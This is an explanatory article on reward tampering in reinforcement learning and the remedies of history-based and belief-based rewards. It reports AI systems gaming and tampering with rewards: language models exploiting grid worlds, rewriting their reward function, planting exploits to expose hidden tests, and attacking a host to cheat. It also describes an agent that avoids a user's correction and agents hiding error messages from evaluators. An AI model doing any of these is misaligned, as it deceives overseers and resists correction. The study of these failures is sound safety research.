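# Reward designs that do not reward observations directly: histories, beliefs and reasoning

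## How an agent can be paid for appearances

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent takes actions, receives a number called the reward, and gradually shifts towards the actions that lead to more reward. Designers choose the reward so that it rises when the agent does the intended task. But they nearly always have to compute it from what a sensor, a program or a person observes, so an agent can raise its reward by changing what is observed without doing the task.

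Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by computing the reward from something else: the full record of what the agent did and saw, an overseer's approval of each action given before its results, the agent's beliefs about the world, or, in language models, the internal activations and the written reasoning. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) formalised the problem and analysed two of these remedies, computing rewards from histories and from beliefs.

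### States, observations and rewards

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner has a camera. The state is how the flat actually is at a given moment (where the dirt, the chairs and the robot are), whether or not anyone can see it. The observation is the partial information available about the state, here a single camera frame that doesn't show the dust behind the sofa. The history, or trajectory, is the sequence of frames and movements since the robot left its dock, and the policy is the rule by which the robot picks its next movement. The manufacturer has written a short program, the reward function, that counts dirty patches in the latest frame and gives one point whenever it finds none. The intended reward is the one the owner wants, which gives points for a clean floor. The observed reward is the number the program gives, and only this number shapes the policy.

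For many tasks, like giving a helpful answer, nobody can write such a program. Designers then ask people to rate or compare samples of the agent's behaviour and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. The prediction serves as the reward. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) describes how this typically fails when the language model in training learns to exploit the reward model's errors and gets high scores for incoherent or unwanted text. The human raters also work from observations and often see only part of what happened. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a simulated claw that was supposed to grab a ball but learned to hover in front of it, which a human observer mistook for a grasp.

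The standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, has no place for this gap. Time runs in steps t = 1, 2, …, m. At each step the world is in a state S_t, the agent takes an action A_t, and the next state follows with a probability that depends on S_t and A_t alone. The reward is a function of the state, R_t = R(S_t), and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. Everitt and colleagues put an observation between the world and the reward function. In the simplest case, where only the latest observation counts, this gives:

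O_t = O(S_t; Θ^O_t)

R_t = R(O_t)

Θ^O_t (theta) is a parameter that describes how task-relevant features of the world appear in the observation at time t. For the vacuum cleaner, it might take one value for a clean lens, another for a smudged lens and a third for a lens covered by a white sticker. Some variation is harmless, such as the change in the frame when the robot turns round. So the designer has in mind a range of acceptable values, and the agent tampers with its input if it moves Θ^O outside that range.

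The restriction to features that matter for the task is easy to overlook. Holding a photograph in front of a camera changes the relation between dirt on the floor and dirt in the frame. The camera still shows whatever is in front of it, so its relation to the full state is unchanged. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gives a household example in which a person decides to look inside the fridge and at the same time puts a picture of milk in front of their own eyes.

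### Input tampering, reward function tampering and gaming

The vacuum cleaner could get the same score, a point per frame, in three ways. It could pull a white napkin over its lens, which is input tampering. It could overwrite the counting program with one that always gives a point, which is reward function tampering. Or it could leave the lens and program intact and park in front of a spotless white wall, which is gaming a badly specified reward. In this last case, the fault lies with whoever decided to reward clean frames.

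As an example of input tampering, Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car with a bug in its GPS receiver that lets it appear to be at its destination. Once the car finds the bug, it stops driving. Çağatan and Zhao measured similar behavior in small grid worlds, adapted for language models from an older set of safety tests. In one of these, Tomato Watering, the agent earns reward for tomatoes that look watered, and one special square makes all of them look watered. Four models received a text picture of the grid and a list of possible moves. The experimenters recorded both the observed reward and a hidden reward for tomatoes that really had water. GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 observed against 3.41 hidden, while Qwen3-235B-Instruct got 5.01 on both. GPT-5-mini's gap is consistent with an agent exploiting its observation channel. But the models weren't told the goal, so the result is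 only weak evidence of what a model would do if it knew it was fooling its scorer.

Reward function tampering changes the function that turns an observation into a reward, or the feedback that trains that function, but leaves the observation alone. Formally, the agent shifts the reward function's own parameter, Θ^R_t. Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code through a particular sequence of moves, and a capable agent could in principle use it to set the score directly. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews an experiment in which Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of tasks that became steadily easier to game. The models then rewrote their own reward function, without having been trained to do so, in under one per cent of trials in the held-out environments. Retraining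 them on honest behaviour did not eliminate the tampering. The review cautions that a curriculum of this kind is artificial and may not arise in ordinary training.

An agent can game its reward without interfering with anything. Rogero mentions an early experiment in which a boat, rewarded for collecting power-ups, sped round in circles to collect them and never completed its race. In the Boat Race grid world of Çağatan and Zhao, the agent receives reward as it passes arrow tiles around a circuit. GPT-5-mini ended up repeatedly stepping onto one arrow tile and straight back off it. It averaged 9.43 in observed reward, whereas Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which completed proper laps, averaged 24.07. So an agent can settle into gaming without having found the behaviour that earns the most reward.

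Everitt and colleagues count input tampering, in which the reward function works on falsified information, as a kind of gaming. The line between input tampering and other gaming also depends on which variation in the input the designer meant to allow, and designers rarely write that down. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. For example, an accurate camera does not help if the reward function rewards circling.

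### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau gave the first formal statement of input tampering in their 2011 paper *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. According to the discussion forum LessWrong, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier made a similar argument about AIXI, an idealised reinforcement learning agent too demanding for any real computer. He expected AIXI to find ways to control its own reward channel.

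Ring and Orseau split the environment into an inner environment and a delusion box. The inner environment produces an observation, and the box applies a function d to it before it reaches the agent. Each of the agent's actions has two parts, an ordinary move in the inner environment and a program that sets d. At the start, d leaves every observation unchanged. The box represents any means by which an agent might alter its own inputs, from a sticker on a lens to new wiring.

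Rewards lie between 0 and 1 and arrive as part of the observation, so an agent with a working box can have it show a reward of 1 for ever. Whether this is worth trying depends on how sure the agent is that the box exists. Write p for that probability and r̄ for the average reward that the agent expects from honest work in a world with a box. Programming the box is worth at least p × 1, because with probability p the box works and delivers the maximum. Leaving it alone is worth at most p × r̄ + (1 − p) × 1, where the second term makes the generous assumption that honest work earns full reward in every world without a box. Using the box is therefore the better choice whenever

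p > p × r̄ + (1 − p), which rearranges to p > 1/(2 − r̄).

An agent that gets a reward of 0.5 by honest work will turn to the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. If it gets 0.9, the threshold is about 91 per cent. A higher honest reward r̄ raises the threshold, but any r̄ below 1 leaves it short of certainty, and Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, observes that the agent can bring p as close to 1 as it likes by exploring. He also remarks that Ring and Orseau's arguments, though formal in style, are not complete proofs.

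The same reasoning applies to two other idealised agents. A goal-seeking agent, which scores when its observations show that it has reached its goal, would program the box to display the goal. A prediction-seeking agent, which scores by guessing its next input, would program a sequence that is trivial to guess. Both would stop receiving information from outside, because the box's output has to replace it. The reinforcement learner overwrites only the reward and keeps the rest of its observation, so it can still act competently in the world after its reward has become meaningless. Ring and Orseau also consider an environment that can rewrite the agent's code. Under simplifying conditions, the optimal reinforcement learner then behaves exactly like an agent whose sole task is to survive, because once its reward is fixed at 1, it can lose that reward only by losing the code that keeps it there.

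Only a knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box. It gains by ruling out hypotheses about its environment, and a box that runs the agent's own program gives it no information about the world behind the box. Hibbard objects that such an agent is too specialised to build on, because most designers want a particular job done. He proposes an early form of belief-based reward instead.

### How to read a causal influence diagram

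Ring and Orseau had to compare expected values separately for each type of agent. Some of these questions can be settled by drawing a causal influence diagram. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines this as a graph without cycles that has three types of node: decisions, drawn as squares; the utility or reward that the agent maximises, drawn as diamonds; and everything else, drawn as circles. A solid arrow from X to Y means that X may causally affect Y. An arrow into a decision, usually dotted, marks information that the agent has when it decides. One of the paper's examples is a recommendation system that picks posts to get clicks. An arrow runs directly from the posts to the clicks, and a longer path runs through the user's opinions. The designers want the system to suit its posts to the user's interests, but the longer path shows that it might also gain by pushing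 the user towards opinions that make clicks more predictable.

X is an instrumental goal for an agent if the agent can bring X about and doing so would raise its reward. In a causal diagram, this requires a path of arrows from the decision to X and another from X to the reward. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) gives a test for whether X is an instrumental goal, which is whether the agent's reward would depend on its influence on X if it could set that influence separately from all the other effects of its decision.

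For input tampering the path is

A_1 → Θ^O_2 → O_2 → R_2.

In the tampering path, the agent's first action changes how the world appears in the next observation (the sticker goes on the lens), and the reward function rewards that observation. Honest work follows the path A_1 → S_2 → O_2 → R_2, in which the robot removes some dirt, the frame shows less dirt, and the robot receives points. Both paths affect the reward through O_2, so a function of O_2 alone cannot distinguish them. Everitt and colleagues base their Claim 6 on the tampering path. It states that a standard reinforcement learning agent "may have an instrumental goal to tamper with its RF-inputs", where RF is short for reward function.

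A path through X shows only that the agent may have an incentive to control X, because an arrow permits one thing to depend on another without requiring it. Suppose the reward function gives one point for every frame, whatever the frame contains. The diagram could look exactly the same, but putting a sticker on the lens would not increase the robot's reward. If no path leads from the agent's decision through X to a reward, however, the agent cannot raise its reward by way of X, whatever numbers are filled in. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) proves that a diagram with a single decision is compatible with a control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. "Compatible" means that at least one way of filling in the numbers produces the incentive. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence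 Diagrams. Part I* (2019) also states a related criterion in terms of whether a suitable parameterisation exists.

A designer can therefore use a diagram to rule out an instrumental goal, but not to prove that one is present. Even ruling one out is reliable only if no arrow was left out by mistake. If the manufacturer forgot that the robot's brush can reach its lens, a valid proof from the diagram does not show that the robot itself lacks the goal.

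### Rocks, diamonds and a taped lens

Everitt and colleagues use a running example of a small grid world with rocks, a diamond and a goal area. The agent pushes objects by walking into them, and its task is to bring diamonds, but not rocks, to the goal area. In the version for input tampering, the agent and the reward function share the same view, which covers only the four tiles above and to the right of the agent. The reward depends on the number of diamonds in the most recent observation of the goal area, for example one point per diamond.

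Two other tiles let the agent tamper with its view. Visiting one adds a fake diamond to a tile in the view, and visiting the other adds a fake rock. The fakes stay in the same place in the view wherever the agent walks. Adding a fifth fake removes all the fakes.

The grid holds one real diamond, so an honest agent can show at most one diamond in the goal area and earns 1 point per step. A tampering agent visits the fake-diamond tile until all four visible tiles show a diamond, then walks to where the goal area is in view and earns 4 points per step without delivering a diamond. The intended reward is 1 for the honest agent and 0 for the tampering agent. The tampering agent also has no reason to deliver the real diamond afterwards, because the tape would cover it.

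Tampering takes longer to start earning points. Suppose honest work needs 2 steps before the points begin and tampering needs 14. Over an episode of m steps, the honest agent earns m − 2 points and the tampering agent earns 4 × (m − 14), so tampering earns more in any episode longer than 18 steps. In shorter episodes the same reward function favours honest work, and a designer who tested only those would see nothing wrong. An agent that never found the right sequence of visits would also look well behaved, so the problem mainly concerns agents capable enough to find such sequences.

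### Why it matters whether the agent shares the camera

An agent that tapes over the lens of a shared camera must then navigate with worse observations. The diagram represents this effect as a path from the observation O_t through the agent's next action A_t to the later reward R_{t+1}, because better observations help the agent choose actions that earn more reward. This gives the agent some reason to keep its observations accurate, and Everitt and colleagues accept that it somewhat curbs the incentive to tamper. The size of the effect depends on the task. In the grid world, the agent only has to reach the goal area and stay there, so it needs little information from the camera. An agent that had to keep finding new diamonds would lose more reward by taping over the lens.

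If the reward function has its own camera on the ceiling and the agent keeps the one on its body, the net incentive to tamper is stronger than when both use the body camera. The agent's camera now affects reward only through the agent's actions, so the only possible instrumental goal for that camera is to make it more informative. The ceiling camera directly affects the reward, but the agent doesn't need it to navigate, so it can cover that camera and still find its way.

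Language models that write code usually work under the separate arrangement, because a test program scores the result and the model gets its information from files and tool outputs. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, detected cheating at a higher rate in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run on the same test harness. The cheating included exploits that the model put in its submissions to expose a task's hidden tests. Rogero reports that in July 2026 OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on the tests they had been set. He finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more often.

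## Rewarding the whole history

Covering the lens pays off because the reward function looks only at the latest frame, and the frame does not show how it came about. A history-based reward function takes in everything the agent has seen and done so far:

R_t = R(O_1, A_1, …, O_t, A_t).

Suppose two runs in the rocks-and-diamonds grid both end with a frame that shows a diamond in the goal area. In the first run, the agent pushed the real diamond there. In the second, it visited the tile that tapes a fake diamond to its lens. A history-based reward can differ between the two runs because only the second history includes the moves to the tape tile.

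A reward function can receive the whole history and still ignore most of it. If it only counts the diamonds in the last frame, it is as easy to fool as a function that sees only that frame. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) lets the reward function read the full history of actions and observations, but still lists corrupted observations as a largely unsolved problem. So the designer also has to choose a function that makes good use of the history.

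### The proof that a suitable reward exists

Claim 7 of Everitt and colleagues is that some history-based reward function avoids the input tampering problem if some deterministic policy, π*, reliably performs the task. A deterministic policy picks exactly one action for each possible history.

At each step k, the history up to O_k fixes the action that π* would take, which we can write π*(O_1, A_1, …, O_k). The history also contains A_k, the action the agent really took. The reward function can therefore check, step by step, whether the agent has done what π* would have done. Now define the reward as follows:

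R_t = 1 if A_k = π*(O_1, A_1, …, O_k) for every k ≤ t, and R_t = 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows π* for m steps collects m points, which is the maximum. An agent that first departs from π* at step k collects only k − 1 points. It can't earn the rest, because the wrong action stays in the record whatever the camera shows afterwards. To earn the maximum, an agent must act as π* would in every situation that arises. Since π* does the task, an agent that tampers instead earns less.

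Two policies that differ only in situations that never came up produce identical histories, so a history does not determine the whole policy. The proof still holds, because those differences never affected what the agent did.

In the grid, the best honest policy is to step up once, step right once, and then stop. Over 100 steps, the original reward, which depended on the latest observation, gave the honest agent 98 points and the tampering agent 344. With the new reward, the honest agent gets 100. An agent that ever visits a tape tile gets at most 2, because it has to keep moving when π* would have stopped.

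With a history-based reward, the causal diagram still contains the tampering path, because the reward function still takes the taped observation as input. Everitt and colleagues' other remedies keep the variable that the agent might tamper with off every path to the reward. A history-based reward instead removes the gain from tampering, so a designer can't confirm from the diagram alone that it works.

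The proof also relies on an accurate record of actions. In the model, Θ^O can distort what the camera shows, but the history records the agent's actions exactly as it took them. The claim therefore doesn't cover a robot that could edit its own log of motor commands.

### Aligned histories and observation-utility maximisers

Everitt and colleagues took the argument from *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), which lists ways an agent's incentives can go wrong, such as harmful side effects or resistance to being switched off. Let H be the set of histories in which the agent behaves as intended and avoids all of these problems. The paper argues that if H is not empty, there is a reward function whose optimal policies produce only histories in H. One such function rewards the agent every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to H.

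As stated, this also needs Everitt and colleagues' requirement that some policy reliably performs the task. Suppose a coin toss determines whether a side effect happens, whatever the agent does. The histories without the side effect make up a non-empty H, but no policy can guarantee one of them.

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) trace the concept to Daniel Dewey, who in 2011 called an agent that maximises a function of its history an observation-utility maximiser. In their account, an ordinary reinforcement learner treats its reward function as a black box and tries to predict the number that comes out, so any way of raising that number serves its goal. Dewey's agent instead applies its utility function directly to the histories it expects. It can still be unsure what the right function is and improve its estimate over time, but its designers then have to specify how it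 should learn from evidence, which Demski and Garrabrant consider difficult to do without creating new problems.

Dewey also pointed out that any agent can be described as an observation-utility maximiser. The construction in Claim 7 shows why. If we reward an agent for as long as it follows a particular deterministic policy, that policy is optimal, even if it heads straight for the tape. Rewards based on histories can therefore support bad behaviour as well as good.

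### What the designer would have to know

The reward function in the proof contains a complete solution to the task. To write it for a vacuum cleaner, the manufacturer would need to know the right movement for every sequence of frames, and could then install that policy without any training. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the solution is "conceptually simple, but perhaps impractical". Even if a robot found a better, shorter route, it would get no reward from its first new turn onwards. A useful reward function rewards the agent for completing the task and lets it find an efficient way to do so.

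The assumption that a reliable policy exists can also fail. Suppose a diamond is equally likely to be behind either of two doors, the agent can open only one, and nothing it observes indicates which door is right. Every policy fails half the time. If the agent could look through a window first, the policy "look, then open the right door" would be reliable, and a history-based reward could reward it. Everitt and colleagues call the assumption weak but not entirely trivial. When the environment is random or unknown, the assumption typically requires observations that carry some information about the features that matter for the task.

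The number of histories is another obstacle. With 4 possible actions and 10 possible observations, each step has 40 possible outcomes, so there are 40^10, or about 10^16, histories after ten steps. A designer who assigned rewards to a million of them every second would need more than 300 years. A reward on the latest observation needs only ten numbers. So any practical history-based reward has to classify histories by some short rule.

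### Short rules for long histories

Researchers in planning had looked for such rules long before anyone applied them to tampering. In *Rewarding Behaviors*, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996) wanted to reward a robot for delivering coffee, but only if somebody had asked for it. The state just after delivery is the same either way, so the reward has to depend on the past. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) describes how the robot can otherwise learn to make coffee always or never, depending on how often people ask for it and the penalty for making it. For instance, if an ordered cup earns a reward of 1, an unwanted cup earns nothing and making any cup subtracts 0.3, a robot that can't tell whether there is an order should make coffee constantly when orders are open more than 30 per cent of the time, and otherwise not at all.

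Bacchus and colleagues attached rewards to formulas in a logic of the past, with operators such as "previously", "at some point in the past" and "since". At each step the agent receives the rewards for all the formulas that are true of its history. Small differences in a formula can greatly change which behavior is rewarded. Under the formula "there is coffee now, and at some point there was a request", the agent can keep getting rewards for coffee after a single request. To reward only one cup per request, the formula must also require that no coffee has arrived since the request. A set of formulas with different deadlines can give larger rewards for faster service.

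The agent can evaluate such a formula without storing its whole history. "There was a request at some point" is true now if there is a request now or if it was true one step ago, so a single yes-or-no variable is enough. Bacchus and colleagues give an algorithm that works out what has to be remembered and adds it to the state. The reward then depends only on the enlarged state, so standard methods for Markov decision processes apply again.

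In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte and Klassen (2020) store this memory in a finite state machine. At each step, a labelling function identifies what has just happened, and the machine moves to a new state accordingly and outputs a reward. *Reward Learning using Structural Motifs in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the example of a robot that delivers mail. The machine begins in a state that gives no reward, moves to another when the robot collects the mail, and from there gives a reward for the delivery. Such a machine can handle sequences, loops and conditions, but it can't keep an unbounded count because its memory is finite. The original machines produce only fixed rewards, and *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) extends them to rewards that vary randomly.

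A machine with two internal states would be enough for the rocks-and-diamonds grid. It starts in the state "clear", where it gives one point for each diamond seen in the goal area. When the agent steps onto a tape tile, which can be computed from the starting position and the moves, the machine switches to "taped" and gives no more points. The honest agent still earns 98 points in 100 steps and can choose its own route. But the designer has to know about the tape tiles in advance. If there were a third one that nobody had noticed, the agent could use it and keep getting points. The reward in the proof of Claim 7 avoids this problem only because it forbids every policy but one.

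A similar machine could stop some gaming that doesn't involve tampering. In the Boat Race grid, the language model kept stepping on and off a single arrow tile. It would have gained nothing by doing this if the machine had rewarded each arrow only after the model had crossed the previous one on the circuit.

Most of this research assumes the labels are correct. In *Neural Reward Machines* (2024), the labelling function reads events from the state of the environment. A real mail robot would have to detect them with a camera, and a picture of a mailbag might trigger the same label as a mailbag. If the agent can trigger false labels, the reward rule is applied to a false history. Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, replace all-or-nothing formulas with graded ones so the agent receives more frequent feedback during training, but their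 method also relies on a labelling function.

### Tasks that no reward on states can express

Some tasks can be expressed by a reward that depends on history but not by one that depends only on the current state. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel and colleagues (2021) studied tasks specified as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. For each kind, they found tasks that no reward function on the current state can express. They also gave efficient algorithms that test whether a task is expressible and, if it is, construct the reward. They left rewards that depend on history to later work.

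A state-based reward can fail on a task as simple as cleaning two rooms. Suppose a robot alternates between the kitchen and the hall, and in each room it can either vacuum or mop. The owner wants it to vacuum one room and mop the other, but doesn't mind which. Let k_v, k_m, h_v and h_m be the rewards for vacuuming or mopping in the kitchen and the hall. The acceptable policies earn k_v + h_m and k_m + h_v per round, and the unacceptable ones earn k_v + h_v and k_m + h_m. The two acceptable policies together earn the same total as the two unacceptable ones, so they can't both earn more than both of the others. A history-based reward can solve this by giving a point whenever the robot does something different from what it did in the previous room.

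The designer could also include the previous action in the state, and an ordinary reward would then be enough. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) instead replaces the single reward with several numbers, which can express any set of deterministic policies without using history.

Rewarding the whole history doesn't help with every such task. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) illustrates Abel and colleagues' result with two policies that make the same choice in the starting state and differ only in a state that neither reaches. Neither a reward on states nor a history-based reward can rank one policy above the other, because both policies always produce the same history.

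### Two worlds with the same history

The same limit applies when the policy is the same but the world differs. Suppose the vacuum cleaner spends a morning on its dock with its camera pointing at the living room floor. In one world the owner has swept the floor. In another the floor is filthy, but a child has taped a photograph of a clean floor over the lens. The robot does nothing and records the same frames in both worlds, so a history-based reward function has to give the same reward in both, although the intended reward is 1 in the first and 0 in the second.

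Everitt and Hutter define the true utility of a history in a way that handles this case. It is the average of the utilities of all the sequences of states that could lie behind the history, weighted by how probable each one is given that history:

Ũ(history) = E[U(S_1, S_2, …) | history].

If the child is responsible for 5 per cent of such mornings, this is 0.95. A reward function that always returns that value gives 0.95 too much reward in the world with the photograph and 0.05 too little in the other.

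These errors cancel out on average. By the law of total expectation, the average of Ũ over the histories that a policy produces equals the average of the true utility U under that policy. A reward equal to Ũ therefore ranks policies correctly, even though it is often wrong on a particular morning. The robot also cannot gain by encouraging the child. If it had spent the previous evening rolling up to the child with a photograph on its back, the history would include this, so the probability of a covered lens would be higher and the reward would be lower.

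This is stronger than Claim 7 in one respect, because the reward no longer prescribes a single policy. But the designer must now know the true probability of every situation that could have produced a history, and the agent must have no information missing from the record. If the robot had a private second camera that showed it the photograph, it could stay on its dock on exactly the mornings when the lens was covered. The 5 per cent figure would then be wrong for those mornings, and the reward function could not detect the error.

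### Why the reward function itself still needs protection

So far the reward function has stayed the same throughout the episode. Now suppose that the agent can change it, and that π* earns 1 point per step for 100 steps. At step 10 the agent departs from π* and installs a new function that gives 50 points per step from step 11. The agent gets no point at step 10 under the old function, but it ends up with 9 + 90 × 50 = 4,509 points instead of 100. Everitt and colleagues point out that once the original function has been replaced, it can't reduce the agent's reward. If no function could give more than 1 point per step, the agent would gain nothing by replacing the original, because π* already earns the maximum.

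The remedy is to combine the history-based reward with a method that protects the reward function. One such method is current reward function optimisation, which Everitt and colleagues trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on self-modifying programs. The agent predicts the histories that might follow from its actions and scores them all with its current reward function. At step 10 it would predict the history in which it installs the new function and give that history 9 points under the old one. Everitt and Hutter think this probably requires an agent that plans with an explicit model of its environment. They leave open how to do it for agents that learn only the value of each action.

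An agent of this kind may also protect its reward function from its designers. In another version of the grid, the reward function wrongly favours rocks until the agent walks past a user, who corrects the function. An agent that foresees how the correction would change its later behaviour avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. To prevent this, Everitt and colleagues propose that the agent plan as if its current reward function would govern all its later actions. It then has no reason to avoid or seek the correction, and in the grid it ends up collecting diamonds.

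For this to work, the reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions and must not reward or punish changes to itself. The second condition is harder to meet when the reward depends on the whole history, because the history may include observations of the reward function being changed.

Everitt and colleagues also discuss agents that treat the user's feedback as evidence about the intended reward, and agents that use the reward function that would have resulted if they had followed a fixed, safe policy. Either can use a history-based reward. Under similar assumptions, neither has a reason to corrupt the feedback, but both may still want more of it, and an agent might even forcefully interrogate the user to get it.

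## When people judge histories they only partly see

The proof that a suitable history-based reward exists assumes the designer already knows what the agent should do in every situation. Most designers don't know this, but people can often tell which of two attempts went better. So designers show people pieces of the agent's history and train a reward model on their choices. People can only judge what they see in those pieces, and they may be wrong about what happened.

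### Learning a reward from comparisons

In a typical comparison, an evaluator watches two short segments of behaviour and picks the better one. The reward model gives each step a reward, and the sum of these rewards is the segment's return, G. The designer assumes that the evaluator prefers segment A to segment B with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(G(A) − G(B)))).

This is the Bradley-Terry model, from a 1952 paper on ranking by paired comparisons. The positive number β describes how reliably the evaluator picks the segment with the higher return.

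Suppose a reward model gives the vacuum cleaner's three steps rewards of 0, 1 and 1 in segment A, and 0, 0 and 1 in segment B. The returns are 2 and 1, so with β = 1 the formula predicts that evaluators will prefer A 73 per cent of the time. If they actually prefer A 90 per cent of the time, training widens the gap between the returns towards 2.2, the gap at which the formula predicts 90 per cent. Training fits many pairs at once, and the agent then learns from the fitted rewards.

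Comparisons depend only on differences between returns, so they can't show whether every return is 10 points too high. This is harmless because adding the same number to every return doesn't change the best policy. Lang, Foote and colleagues explain in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) that enough comparisons determine the return of every history up to an added constant, if evaluators see the full state and choose according to the formula.

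Paul Christiano and colleagues made the method widely known in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They trained simulated robots and agents that played Atari games from people's choices between short video clips. One robot learned to do a backflip, though nobody had written a reward function for it. The simulated robot hand that only seemed to grasp a ball dates from the same year.

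Some preferences depend on earlier steps, such as wanting coffee only after asking for it. Joseph Early and colleagues (2022) therefore trained reward models with a memory, using one label for each whole trajectory. In *Preference Transformer* (2023), Changyeon Kim and colleagues computed each step's reward from the history so far and weighted each step, so a few important steps can determine which trajectory is preferred. These models can represent more preferences, but they still learn from evaluators' judgements and will reproduce the evaluators' mistakes.

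### What the evaluator thinks happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues model these mistakes mathematically. The agent sees the full state at every step, while the evaluator sees only a sequence of observations, o. The evaluator then forms a belief, a probability B(s | o) for each state sequence s that could have produced o, and prefers the observation sequence with the higher expected return under this belief.

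The training algorithm treats these choices as if the evaluator had seen the states themselves. If each state always produces the same observation, the algorithm learns the following return instead of the true one:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′), summed over all state sequences s′.

Here O(s) is the observation sequence that s produces. The designer wants a policy with a high J, the average true return. Training instead searches for a policy with a high J_obs, the average of G_obs, which measures how good the agent's behaviour looks.

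As training changes the policy, the probabilities behind the history-based utility Ũ change too, but the evaluator's belief stays fixed. Lang and colleagues show that J_obs equals J if the evaluator knows the agent's exact policy and reasons perfectly about the environment, but they consider these conditions unrealistic.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

For a given state sequence, the overestimation error is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs, or zero. Let E⁺(π) and E⁻(π) be the averages of these errors under a policy π. Lang and colleagues then define two kinds of failure relative to a reference policy π_ref:

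- Deceptive inflation: E⁺(π) > E⁺(π_ref) and J_obs(π) > J_obs(π_ref).
- Overjustification: E⁻(π) < E⁻(π_ref) and J(π) < J(π_ref).

An agent that inflates looks better than the reference policy, and the evaluator overrates it more than it overrates that policy. The definition does not require intent to deceive. An agent that overjustifies gives up real value to make the evaluator less likely to underrate it. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who uses a whole weekly meeting to go through last week's work in detail, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

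Their main theorem assumes that a given state always produces the same observation. Let π* be a policy that is optimal for J but not for J_obs, and let π_obs be one that is optimal for J_obs but not for J. Then, relative to π*, π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

We can see why from the definitions. Overestimation minus underestimation always equals G_obs − G, so for every policy

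J_obs(π) − J(π) = E⁺(π) − E⁻(π).

Since π_obs has the higher J_obs and π* has the higher J, the left-hand side is larger for π_obs. The right-hand side must be too, so π_obs has more overestimation or less underestimation than π*. More overestimation with a higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and less underestimation with a lower J is overjustification.

### A hidden error message

In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs software and the evaluator reads the log. The agent first installs a graphics driver, which is worth 1 point. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, a package for running computations on graphics cards. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also run the CUDA installation with a command that hides error messages. A successful installation appears in the log either way, but a hidden failure does not, and it subtracts a further r points because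 the user dislikes hidden failures.

If only the driver appears in the log, either the agent stopped there or an installation failed silently. The evaluator assigns probability p_H to the silent failure. The table shows the values for r = 1 in two versions of the example.

| After installing the driver, the agent… | J, if CUDA installs half the time | J_obs, with p_H = 0.5 | J, if CUDA installs one time in ten | J_obs, with p_H = 0.9 |
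|---|---|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| installs CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| installs CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

If CUDA installs successfully half the time, the best policy is to try installing it and log any errors. The evaluator correctly values a visible failure at 1 − 5 = −4. A silent log might mean a hidden failure, worth −5, or an agent that stopped, worth 1, so the evaluator values it at −2. Hiding a failure therefore raises the evaluator's estimate by 2 points, and training selects the policy that hides errors. The evaluator overrates this policy by 1.5 points on average, which is deceptive inflation.

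Hiding errors looks better than logging them whenever p_H is below 5/(5 + r), which is about 83 per cent here. Once the agent always tries to install CUDA and always hides its errors, a log that shows only the driver always means that the CUDA installation failed. An evaluator who noticed this would raise p_H to 1, and the agent would no longer gain by hiding errors.

A suspicious evaluator can also cause harm. When CUDA installs only one time in ten, the agent should stop after the driver. But with p_H = 0.9, the evaluator rates the silent log below a visible failure. Training therefore selects the logged installation, and the agent gives up 3.5 points to show that it isn't hiding anything, which is called overjustification. No value of p_H would lead ordinary training to the best policy here, because trying CUDA with hidden errors produces either the same log as stopping or a visible success.

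Lang and colleagues also trained agents on the choices of a simulated evaluator, in a setting where CUDA installed successfully half the time. As they varied p_H and r, the agents switched between hiding and logging errors at exactly the values the theory predicted.

### When it helps to know the evaluator's beliefs

A designer who knows B can look for a return function that explains the evaluator's choices given what the evaluator believed. But several return functions may explain the same choices. Two of them can differ by a function whose average is zero under the evaluator's belief, whatever the evaluator observes. Lang and colleagues call the set of such differences the ambiguity, and write it as

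ker B ∩ im Γ.

The matrix B maps a return function to the returns that the evaluator expects, and ker B is the set of return functions that B maps to zero. Γ maps rewards for single states to returns for whole sequences, and im Γ is the set of return functions that Γ can produce. If ker B and im Γ share only the zero function, the feedback determines the true return up to a constant.

The feedback in the CUDA example is still ambiguous, because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent used the command that hides errors. Suppose the evaluator considers the two cases equally likely. The feedback then determines only the average reward for these successes, which is 10 points. A reward of 30 for success with the command and −10 for success without it fits the feedback just as well, and an agent trained on it would hide its errors.

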